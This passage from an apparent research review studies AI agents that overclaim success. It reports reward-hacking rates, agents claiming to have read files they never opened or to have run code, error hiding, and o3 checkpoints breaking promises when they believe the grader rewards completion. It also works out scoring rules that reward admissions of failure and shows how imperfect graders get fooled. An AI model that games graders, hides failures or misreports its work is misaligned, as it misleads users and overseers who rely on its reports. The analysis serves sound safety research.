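| Zhang | Severe overselling | 4,788 public coding sessions | 1.8% |

### Are the newest models more honest?

In early December 2026, news stories reported that the newest agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The numbers come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the models released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) adds that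 Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% and that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

A recent release date doesn't guarantee a low rate, and the developer seems to matter at least as much. Cheating is also different from making a false report. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that needs to free up disk space deletes a large file another team is still using, which is cheating whether or not the agent admits it afterwards.

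Models that cheat less do not necessarily overclaim less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in about 10% of runs on a set of trap tasks, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, but seemed to overclaim about as much. In some of the runs that looked like false alarms, Fable 5.2 had described its solution using numbers that differed from those in its code. On one task, its cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7% when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. These are tentative results from a few days' work, but if they hold up, low cheating rates on a test may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests.

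In a test closer to everyday use, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover much more than false reports, so we can't tell from them whether Astra's final reports are more accurate.

### Do pass/fail rewards cause it?

None of these studies changed how a model was trained. They can show that false claims are common, but several causes could produce the same counts.

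Researchers have suspected outcome rewards of causing false claims since at least April 2025, when Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI's o3 had no tool for running code in the tests, yet it often said it had run some, in one case on its own laptop, and defended the claim when users doubted it. Transluce suggested that rewarding a model only for correct answers gives it no incentive to admit what it can't do. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Because OpenAI could inspect its own training, this is probably the most direct evidence that rewards cause such claims in a large model, but it is a developer's brief account of one case.

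Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the argument more general in 2026. He used the term "apparent-success-seeking" for an agent's tendency to try to appear successful even when the user would want to hear about the failure. Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training could produce this tendency. Convincing reports might fool the graders. Or, without any grader being fooled, the training tasks might have been so manageable that the agent always did the work it reported. Training would then never have separated doing the work from announcing it.

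On either account, false claims should become more common as tasks get harder, because doing the work takes more effort but claiming success doesn't. Smyth and colleagues point out that the evaluation group METR found cheating concentrated on its hardest tasks. But in Advani's AppWorld data, agents claimed success in 88% of their failures on the easiest tasks and only 70% on the hardest.

One explanation for this is honest error. On an easy task an agent can fix most of the problems it notices, so the failures that remain are mainly those it didn't notice. Honest error is also a good explanation for the upload to the wrong place and for some of the failures on OverclaimBench's proofs, where agents that approved a flawed proof restated the bad step in its correct form, as if they had recognised a familiar argument and stopped checking. But it is a poor explanation for agents claiming to have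 read files they never opened, which happened in hundreds of OverclaimBench runs.

Lost records of earlier work are unlikely to be the main reason agents give misleading reports. Transluce raised this as a possible explanation for o3, whose private reasoning was discarded between turns, so it couldn't look back at how it had reached an answer. Subagents create a similar problem, because the main agent may see only their summaries. But in the main OverclaimBench experiment, Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models never used subagents, and all the files would have fit into their context at once. Between 59% and 96% of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. This doesn't rule out forgetting, because a model can overlook information that is in its context.

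Imitation could also explain some false claims of success. Language models learn first from human writing, and people mostly write up work they have finished. A summary of code changes or a message from customer service nearly always announces that something is done. A model could end with "you're all set" simply because such messages end that way.

The AppWorld results give this idea some support. The four models date from before developers commonly used reinforcement learning on long agent tasks, yet they claimed success in 67% to 89% of their failures. A high rate of false claims therefore probably doesn't require pass/fail training on agent tasks. Such training might still raise the rate, or keep it high in models that would otherwise have improved. Human feedback on ordinary chat replies could have contributed too, since it can also reward an answer for sounding successful.

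Imitation alone can't explain why models differ so much on the same tasks, from 13% to 79% in Advani's data. They all learned from broadly similar human text, so their later training must matter. It's hard to say which part of that training matters, because developers change the data, the rewards and the model at once. In its account of GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI credits changes to everything from the initial training data to the grading.

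The rankings don't carry over from one test to another either. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of false success in customer service. On OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models misled in 94% of their incomplete reviews, although OpenAI had by then reported training its models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. That training may have taught them to admit when a task is impossible, but not when they skip part of a task they could do. To find out what the reward contributes, researchers have to train copies of the same model under different rewards and compare their claims, as the training experiments with small models do.

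## How large must the reward for admitting failure be to beat guessing?

A developer who wants agents to admit failure can reward them for doing so, penalize wrong claims of success, or do both. Let h be the reward for admitting failure and λ (lambda) the penalty for a wrong claim. A correct claim still earns 1. Assume for now that the grader catches every wrong claim, so the agent loses λ for each one.

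### The break-even point

Suppose an agent has finished working, and there is a probability q that the work is right. If it admits failure, it earns h, whatever the state of the work. If it claims success, it earns 1 with probability q and loses λ with probability 1 − q, which averages

q − (1 − q)λ

Admitting failure therefore pays better when

h > q − (1 − q)λ

The right-hand side equals q(1 + λ) − λ. Adding λ to both sides and dividing by 1 + λ gives

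q < (h + λ)/(1 + λ)

An agent that maximises its average score should admit failure when q is below this threshold and claim success when q is above it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold for models that answer or decline questions, where h = 0 and the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). Extending the derivation to include h takes the same steps.

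The table gives the threshold for several rewards, and shows what an agent with a 60% chance of being right should do under each.

| h | λ | Admit failure when q is below | Average for claiming at q = 0.6 | Better report at q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Claim |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Claim |
| 0 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Admit |
| 0 | 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Admit |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Claim |
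| 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Admit |

The first row is ordinary pass/fail grading, under which an admission never beats a claim. When h = 1, the threshold is 1 whatever the penalty, so a claim never beats an admission. An admission can beat a claim even if its score is negative. If a wrong claim scores −1 and an admission scores −0.5, the threshold is 0.25, so admitting failure is the better choice when the claim has less than a 25% chance of being right.

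Several training experiments with question-answering models use rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that these rewards fix the threshold at 0.5 regardless of the question's difficulty, and proposes a reward that adapts to difficulty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and makes the reward for declining adjustable. By the formula above, raising that reward from 0 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75.

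### Exams and Chow's rule

Examiners had to discourage guessing long before language models existed. Kalai and colleagues list exams that deduct points for wrong answers or used to, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. If a question has five options, and a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, a blind guess scores 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0 on average. The threshold formula also shows that guessing breaks even at a one-in-five chance of being right, since 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

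A student who can rule out one option gains a sixteenth of a point on average by guessing among the other four. But a student who hates losing points might still leave the question blank, and would then score lower on average than a bolder student who knows just as much. The formula assumes that test-takers care only about their average score.

C. K. Chow worked out the general rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems, which sort inputs into categories and can reject an input instead of guessing. In the version given by *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), a mistake costs 1, a rejection costs c and a correct answer costs nothing. The best system rejects an input when its most likely category has a probability of at most 1 − c. The threshold for agents is the same rule in different units. Subtracting every payoff from 1 and dividing by 1 + λ turns an admission into a cost of

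c = (1 − h)/(1 + λ)

With h = 0.4 and λ = 1, for example, c is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.7, as in the table.

To follow Chow's rule, an agent only needs to determine whether q is above the threshold, not estimate it precisely. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system should answer if the probability is above 0.8. Whether it is above 0.88 or above 0.96 makes no difference.

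The agent also needs an accurate estimate of its chance of success. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule like this one provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the estimate is accurate. Suppose an agent estimates that its work is 95% likely to be right when the true figure is 50%. With a penalty of 3, it will claim success and lose an average of 1 point. Raising the penalty to 9 puts the threshold at 0.9, so the agent still claims success and loses an average of 4 points. In a single decision, a larger penalty increases the loss from overconfidence without correcting it. Over many training runs, the losses might teach the model to be less confident.

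### Different payoffs, same threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a confidence target t, which follows from this formula. With no reward for declining, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). Setting this equal to t gives λ = t/(1 − t).

The paper's later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, calls a penalty of L for a wrong answer "strategically equivalent" to a reward of L/(1 + L) for abstaining. It prefers the reward because rewards are easier to understand.

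The two are equivalent because adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which choice has the higher average payoff.

Other papers use further versions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that keeps every payoff between −1 and 1, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* subtracts the threshold from the score of every answer. At a threshold of 0.75, the four versions look like this:

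| Version | Right | Declines or admits failure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| The *Nature* paper | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

By the same arithmetic, combining a reward h below 1 with a penalty λ gives the same threshold as a penalty of (h + λ)/(1 − h) alone. For example, a reward of 0.4 and a penalty of 1 give the same threshold as a penalty of about 2.33 with no reward.

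A model that is only told the payoffs may respond differently to equivalent versions of them. In *I-CALM* (2026), Zong, Li and colleagues described payoffs to GPT-5 mini in the prompt, without training it on them. Whenever the model declined to answer, they made it give its best guess and checked whether that was right. With payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for declining, the model withheld 48% of the answers it would have got wrong.

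When the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 to 100, the model withheld 47% of its wrong answers, practically the same as before. It should have declined almost everything, because the confidence threshold for answering had risen from 0.7 to 0.994. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40 increased the share withheld to 78%, but declining then earned 40 times as many points as a correct answer, so a score-maximiser would never have answered. Zong and colleagues also found that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number changed very little, as expected, because it leaves the threshold unchanged.

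### The same threshold can train differently

Equivalent payoffs can also have different effects in training. GRPO's original formula divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and He and colleagues show that this division can completely remove the effect of the penalty's size.

Suppose a group of eight attempts contains six wrong claims and two admissions, with h = 0. If the penalty is 1, the average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each admission gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong claim gets −0.58. If the penalty is 9, the average and standard deviation are both nine times as large, and the advantages are the same. The size of the penalty doesn't affect the advantages in any group with only two different rewards.

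The penalty's size does matter in a group with all three outcomes. In a group with one correct claim, one wrong claim and two admissions, a penalty of 1 gives the admissions an advantage of 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages them. A penalty of 9 raises their advantage to about +0.49. But He and colleagues found that groups like this were rare and became rarer as training went on.

This probably explains why an earlier model failed to adjust to different thresholds. Wu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems, telling it a randomly chosen threshold each time and applying the matching penalty for wrong answers. The model declined to answer about as often whatever the threshold was, and it declined too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once. When He and colleagues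 stopped dividing by the standard deviation, their model learned to tell thresholds apart, and when they restored the division, it mostly stopped doing so.

Without the division, a few attempts with high thresholds can dominate the training, because the penalty is 9 at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. Multiplying all rewards and penalties by 1 − t keeps the penalty below 1 without moving the threshold, but a model trained on these smaller values from the start barely learned to distinguish the thresholds. With the full values it learned sooner, but its rate of declining swung sharply. He and colleagues settled on starting with the full values and shrinking them gradually.

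All of these payoffs recommend the same decision at every value of q. A developer can't choose among them using the threshold formula alone.

### Paying only for accurate admissions

So far an admission has earned h even if the work was fine. A developer might prefer to pay only when the work really did fail, so that an agent can't collect the reward by disowning good work. An admission then earns h with probability 1 − q and nothing otherwise, and it beats a claim when

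h(1 − q) > q − (1 − q)λ

Dividing by 1 − q gives

h > q/(1 − q) − λ

Solving for q gives a threshold of (h + λ)/(1 + h + λ). This extends the published formula to a case the papers above don't work out.

| h | λ | Threshold if every admission earns h | Threshold if only accurate admissions earn h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

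With no penalty and h = 0.5, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3. An agent that is 40% sure its work passed would admit failure under the first scheme but claim success under the second, because admitting failure now has an expected score of only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, compared with 0.4 for claiming success. Full credit for accurate admissions raises the threshold only to 1/2. The agent then earns 1 point for correctly reporting either outcome, so it should report the more likely one.

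To reward agents this way, the grader has to check the work even when the agent says it failed. For many agents this is easy, because a program can run the hidden tests or compare the databases. A model that declines to answer a question leaves nothing to check, so Zong and colleagues had to ask for its best guess. In their main setting, which also gave GPT-5 mini some principles about honesty, their figures imply that this guess was wrong for about 80% of the questions it declined and right for the other 20%.

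Suppose the developer adds this reward to an ordinary check of the end state, so that working code earns 1 whatever the report says and an accurate admission of failure earns an extra h. If the code works with probability q, reporting failure averages q + (1 − q)h, while claiming success averages at most q. Even an agent that is 95% sure of its fix would then do better to report failure, since it still earns the 1 if the code works. To prevent this, the developer has to reduce the reward when an agent reports failure on work that succeeded.

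### Admitting failure before or after trying

The threshold formula describes an agent that has finished and is still unsure. An agent that hasn't started yet faces a different choice.

Suppose the agent has a probability p of succeeding if it tries, and that afterwards it will know for certain whether it succeeded. If it quits at once, it earns h. If it tries, it claims success when it succeeds and admits failure when it doesn't, which earns on average

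p + (1 − p)h

This exceeds h by p(1 − h), so trying is better for any h below 1, as long as the agent has some chance of success. With p = 0.3 and h = 0.1, trying earns 0.37 on average and quitting earns 0.1.

Once the agent knows it has failed, q is 0. A false claim then earns nothing, or loses λ, so any positive h makes admission the better report. If agents could always check their work perfectly, a developer could offer a tiny reward for admissions and get honest reports without discouraging agents from trying. Developers need larger rewards and penalties only because agents usually have some doubt about whether they succeeded.

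An agent is often less sure of some attempts than others. For example, its own tests might pass 40% of the time, leaving it 90% sure of its work, and fail 60% of the time, leaving it 5% sure. Any threshold between 0.05 and 0.9 would then make the agent claim success after a pass and admit failure after a fail, so a reward of 0.1 with no penalty would be enough.

Unlike pass/fail grading, a reward for admitting failure gives the agent a reason to run the tests even when it has no time left to fix anything. In this example, an agent that skips the tests has a 39% chance of being right, so with h = 0.1 it would claim success and earn 0.39 on average. If it runs the tests, it earns an average of 0.9 by claiming success after a pass and 0.1 by admitting failure after a fail, which averages 0.42 overall. Running the tests therefore raises its average reward by 0.03. With h = 0.5, the increase would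 be 0.16.

An agent can also give up partway through. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study a model that can stop reasoning at any point for a fixed reward. Under their rule, it stops when the estimated chance of finishing with a correct answer falls below that reward. In their tests, a small program estimated this chance from the model's internal activity. On one set of mathematics olympiad problems, Phi-3 normally got 16% right. When the rule stopped it on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for other ways of deciding when to stop.

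This rule saves a lot of computation, but it can make an agent stop too early when the agent will be able to check the result. Suppose the chance of success has fallen to 0.3 and stopping earns 0.4. Under the rule, the agent stops. If it instead keeps going and can still admit failure at the end, it earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 on average. Davidov and colleagues discuss a related benefit, which they call the "option value of waiting", for runs that look hopeless early on and then recover.

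### When effort has a cost

Trying is always better in these sums because it costs nothing. In practice a developer might subtract a little reward for each step, to save computing time. Let k be the total cost of trying. An agent that will know the result then earns p + (1 − p)h − k by trying, so it should try only when

p > k/(1 − h)

If attempting a task subtracts 0.05 from the reward and admitting failure earns nothing, any task with more than a 5% chance of success is worth attempting. That threshold rises to 10% at h = 0.5, 20% at h = 0.75, and 50% at h = 0.9. At h = 0.95, an attempt certain to succeed would earn no more than admitting failure without trying. So a large h can teach an agent to report failure honestly on tasks it never seriously attempted.

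An agent halfway through a task should ignore the work it has already done and compare its chance of success with the cost of the remaining steps. If those steps cost 0.1 and h is 0.5, it should give up when its chance of success drops below 20%.

Penalties have an advantage over partial credit when the agent's payoff includes an effort cost, k. A reward of 0.75 for admitting failure with no penalty and a penalty of 3 for a false claim with no reward both set the reporting threshold at 0.75. But success earns only 0.25 more than quitting under the first scheme, compared with a full point more under the second. With k = 0.05, a well-informed agent needs a 20% chance of success to start work under partial credit and only a 5% chance under the penalty. The gaps between payoffs are four times as large under the penalty, which leaves the choice of report unchanged but makes the effort cost smaller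 by comparison.

Partial credit has one advantage over a penalty because it rewards the agent for admitting failure. If a run that ends without a report scores 0, an agent facing only a penalty scores the same whether it admits failure or runs out of time, and in the second case the user gets no explanation. This is common enough to plan for. In Advani's AppWorld data, agents stopped without recording whether they had succeeded in more than a thousand runs.

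Rewarding only accurate admissions can also give an agent a reason to destroy its own work. Suppose an agent is 40% sure its work is correct, h is 0.5 and there is no penalty. A claim earns 0.4 on average and an admission earns 0.3. But if the agent first undoes its work, so that it has certainly failed, an admission earns the full 0.5. Undoing possibly correct work is then the best option, even if effort doesn't reduce the agent's reward. In general, this is true whenever q is below the original threshold of (h + λ)/(1 + λ). Under the scheme that rewards every admission, the agent could earn the same 0.5 without undoing anything.

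These predictions assume an agent that maximises its score. A real model may never discover sabotage during training, but it can much more easily discover that giving up is rewarded. A small h limits both problems, and a penalty can then raise the reporting threshold as far as the developer wants. For example, an h of 0.1 and a penalty of 2.6 give a threshold of 0.75, and a well-informed agent with an effort cost of 0.05 would still try any task with more than about a 6% chance of success.

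### One setting cannot suit every user

The right threshold also depends on how much a mistake would harm the user. The *Nature* paper points out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of a lift. Similarly, an agent that wrongly reports finishing a draft itinerary might waste a few minutes of the user's time, but wrongly reporting that a database migration succeeded could lead a company to lose its records.

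Suppose an admission of failure is worth nothing to either of two users. If a false success does the first user a quarter as much harm as a real success does good, that user's threshold is 0.2. If it does the second user nine times as much harm as a real success does good, the threshold is 0.9. A model trained with a penalty of 1 for false success has a threshold of 0.5. It therefore admits failure on work that is 40% likely to be right, which the first user would rather have, and claims success on work that is 70% likely to be right, even though the second user would rather have a warning.

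Kalai and colleagues say that an ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating the threshold with each question instead, which helps somewhat. In the *Nature* paper's test on 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points under a penalty of 1 when the prompt didn't mention the scoring, and 0.18 when it described an equivalent rule.

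Training can make a model more responsive to the stated threshold, at least when it is answering questions. He and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on thresholds between 0 and 0.9, stating the threshold in each prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which is still below the 90% that the highest threshold requires.

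Most of the shortfall came from subjects where the model had little knowledge. Its accuracy met every threshold tested on two sets of mathematics problems, but fell short by an average of 38 percentage points on a set of obscure factual questions. The model had learned to be more careful when prompted to, but it was poor at judging which of its answers to the obscure questions were correct.

The thresholds used in training also matter. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on questions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of test questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although a lower threshold should make it answer more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75.

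A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model, by estimating how likely an answer is to be right and withholding it if the estimate is too low. Raising the threshold can then never make the system answer more often. Moon tried this with 12 versions of small models, using questions with known answers to convert each model's judgement of its own answer into a probability. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the system answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of questions and used it on a set about more obscure facts, the system answered 29% at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than declining every question would have.

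## How does the answer change when the grader can be fooled?

The thresholds so far assume that the grader catches every wrong claim. If it instead passes a wrong claim with probability u, that claim earns 1 with probability u and loses λ the rest of the time. A claim of success is then worth, on average,

q + (1 − q)[u − (1 − u)λ]

For an agent that knows it has failed, q is 0, and admitting failure pays better when

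h > u − (1 − u)λ

Suppose the grader passes 40% of false claims. With no penalty, the reward for admitting failure, h, has to exceed 0.4, whereas with a perfect grader any positive reward was enough. With a penalty of 0.5, a false claim scores 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average, so h only has to exceed 0.1.

If admitting failure earns nothing, only the penalty for getting caught can discourage false claims. It must exceed u/(1 − u), where u is the share of false claims the grader passes. That threshold is 0.67 when the grader passes 40% of false claims and 9 when it passes 90%.

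### Why penalties fail where checking is weak

The penalty applies only when the grader catches a false claim. At u = 0.4, each extra point of penalty lowers the average value of a false claim by 0.6 points. At u = 0.9, each extra point lowers that average by only 0.1, because nine in ten false claims go uncaught and still earn a full point.

The same thing happens to an agent that is merely unsure of its work. Solving for q, the agent should admit failure when q is below

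1 − (1 − h)/[(1 − u)(1 + λ)]

With a penalty of 3 and no reward for admissions, this threshold is 0.75 under a perfect grader, 0.58 at u = 0.4, and 0 at u = 0.75. The table shows what a developer would need at different values of u. The middle columns apply to an agent that knows it failed.

| False claims passed (u) | h must exceed (no penalty) | λ must exceed (no reward) | λ for a threshold of 0.75 (no reward) |
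|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 39 |

A developer can't just choose a very large penalty, because graders also fail good work. Let w be the probability that the grader rejects a true claim. With w = 0.05 and a penalty of 39, a true claim averages 0.95 − 0.05 × 39 = −1, so an agent that knows it succeeded scores better by reporting failure and taking 0. Some test suites are much worse. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) looked at bug-fixing tasks whose hidden tests wrongly reject correct fixes. In one set of 29 such tasks, the researchers could disable only some of the faulty checks, but 31% of the attempts that had scored zero then passed.

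If admissions earn no reward, the penalty must be above u/(1 − u) to deter false claims and below (1 − w)/w to keep true claims worth making. For u = 0.9 and w = 0.05, the penalty must be between 9 and 19. Such a range exists only if u + w is less than 1, which means the grader passes true claims more often than false ones.

The grader can also miss an honest admission, for example when the agent buries it in a long report. If the grader credits only a share a of admissions, an admission is worth a × h, so h has to be higher. At u = 0.4 with no penalty, h must exceed 0.8 if the grader credits half of all admissions. If it credits a quarter, h must exceed 1.6, which is more than a success earns.

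It is worse still if the grader mistakes the other admissions for false claims and penalizes them. Admitting a known failure then pays better only when

a × h > u − (a − u)λ

If a is smaller than u, a larger penalty makes bluffing more attractive, because the penalty falls on honest agents more often than on dishonest ones. This might well be the case for a developer whose model judge can be misled by a confident closing message.

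### People who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed an early version of this problem, in which people compare an agent's runs but see only part of each one. In its main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards, and the evaluator sees only a log of the terminal's output. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with error messages switched off. If nothing about CUDA appears in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

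Hiding errors doesn't hurt the agent when the installation works, and when it fails, the run may look no worse than one in which the agent didn't try. Whether the agent learns to hide errors therefore depends on how suspicious the evaluator is of a log that shows no errors. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, training teaches the agent to hide them. In simulations, the agent switched to a normal installation at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

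Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help. In a second example, the agent installs another package, and a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log. A distrustful evaluator assumes that the agent skipped it, so the agent learns to turn on long, detailed logs that the evaluator doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, if training on partial views favours an agent that isn't the best, then compared with the best agent it must make its work look better than it is, give up real value to avoid looking worse than it is, or both.

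In Lang and colleagues' model, the evaluator's view depends only on what happened. They explicitly set aside the case of an AI that tells people how its actions turned out. An agent does this in its final report, which gives it another way to mislead the evaluator besides the ones they studied.

### When errors slow learning and when they redirect it

A grader that makes mistakes can still teach a model to do its tasks. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found in *Rate or Fate?* that the direction of learning under GRPO depends on a number, J. This is the share of right solutions the grader passes minus the share of wrong solutions it passes. In the notation used here, J = 1 − w − u. A grader that passes 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5.

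When J is positive, right solutions have a higher advantage on average, so they gradually replace wrong ones, though more slowly than with a perfect grader. When J is 0, training favors neither, and when J is negative, wrong solutions replace right ones. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while deliberately corrupting its rewards, and learning reversed where they predicted. Some penalty can separate true claims from false ones if and only if J is positive.

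This is reassuring about the model's work, but not about the honesty of its reports. A grader with a J of 0.5 will make the model better at its tasks, but it will still give an average reward of 0.4 for a false claim of success on the tasks the model fails. Rad and colleagues also point out that training can't reinforce a right solution that the model never produces. On tasks beyond the model's ability, every attempt is wrong, so if the grader reads the report, the reward may depend mainly on how the report is worded.

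*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested how much random grading error training can tolerate by corrupting a coding model's rewards. The model's highest average test score was 0.892 when 5% of wrong solutions passed and 5% of right ones failed, and still 0.878 when half of the wrong solutions passed. When half of the wrong solutions passed and half of the right ones failed, the peak was 0.781, which may mostly reflect what the model could do before training. Almost every figure comes from a single run, so small differences don't mean much.

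But real graders' errors aren't random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses that gaps in a real test suite are specific to particular tasks and persist, so the same kind of wrong program can pass every time. A model can learn to exploit these gaps.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by training two small models on decimal arithmetic. Both started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a correct grader. Random errors only delayed learning. Consistent false passes did lasting damage:

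| What the grader wrongly passed | What the model learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers close to the right one | To get close | Stalled below the normal level |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" | To open with "Certainly" and mostly reason correctly | Stalled below the normal level |
| Any answer containing "python" | To write code and make up its output | Fell to near zero |

For near misses, the grader was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The rewards within each group were then nearly all the same, so there was little left to learn from.

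For patterns of words, the outcome depended mostly on how often the pattern appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average when graded correctly. Common patterns that went with worse answers ruined the model, while those that went with better answers only made it stall.

A claim of success is presumably a pattern of the second kind, since runs that end with a claim of success are more likely to have succeeded than runs that end with an admission of failure. If the analogy holds, an agent whose grader rewards such claims would keep much of its ability but stop improving, and it would claim success almost every time. This prediction is tentative because it extrapolates far beyond decimal sums.

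When Egashira and colleagues made the grader stricter, so that it passed near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that a grader's error rate matters less than whether the model can find an error and repeat it. One grader it describes had withstood deliberate attacks in testing, but a model still learned to exploit it in training. The review adds that the evidence is strong in a few settings and thin elsewhere.

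So u can change during training, and measuring it once isn't enough. Suppose a judge passes 20% of false claims before training, and the developer sets h at 0.3. If the model then finds phrasing that gets 40% of its false claims past the judge, bluffing will again earn more reward on average than admitting failure.

The training score may not reveal the problem. Bottman and Oblomkov describe work by Moya and colleagues (2026), who derived conditions under which rewards from an imperfect grader rise while correctness falls. For example, if the share of runs that are correct drops from 50% to 45% while the share that fool the grader rises from 10% to 20%, the average score rises from 0.60 to 0.65.

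### Does training make a model follow its grader?

A model could bluff because training reinforced the habit, without representing its grader at all, or it may have learned to work out what the grader wants and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for this second behaviour in OpenAI's o3. The project used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, from a run that trained o3 to be more capable, without safety training.

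The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants agents to be honest and admit failure. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents described what each party rewards but not how AI models behave, so that the copies couldn't simply imitate the models described.

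Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, on a coding task that it couldn't complete without that tool. This is how often the copies broke the promise, in about 300 runs per condition:

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

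The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Its 87% rate was also close to its rate before it read any documents, as we'd expect if it already assumed that finishing the task was what counted. The gap was again much larger for the late checkpoint in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

To check that the model wasn't just becoming more deferential to any authority, Højmark and colleagues also used documents in which the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law on trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over four checkpoints, the model increasingly sided with the grader. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between the other parties.

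The late checkpoint behaved much more like the score-maximiser in the formulas than the small models that didn't respond to Moon's stated payoffs, so the formulas are more relevant to heavily trained models. The 9% is also encouraging, because it suggests that such a model will mostly be honest if it predicts that honesty will score higher. But it may stop being honest wherever it predicts otherwise.

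We should be cautious about this trend because it comes from one training run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways, although the researchers checked several alternative explanations and found none adequate. Breaking a promise isn't the same as falsely reporting that a task is done. These checkpoints also had no safety training, so we can't tell from the results how the released o3 would behave.

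### Checking a sample of runs carefully

If careful checks are too expensive to run every time, a developer can run them on a random sample. Suppose a reliable check covers a share s of runs and imposes a penalty of λ on any false claim it finds, while the ordinary grader scores the other runs without penalties. A false claim then earns (1 − s)u − sλ on average. If admissions earn nothing, honesty pays when

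λ > (1 − s)u/s

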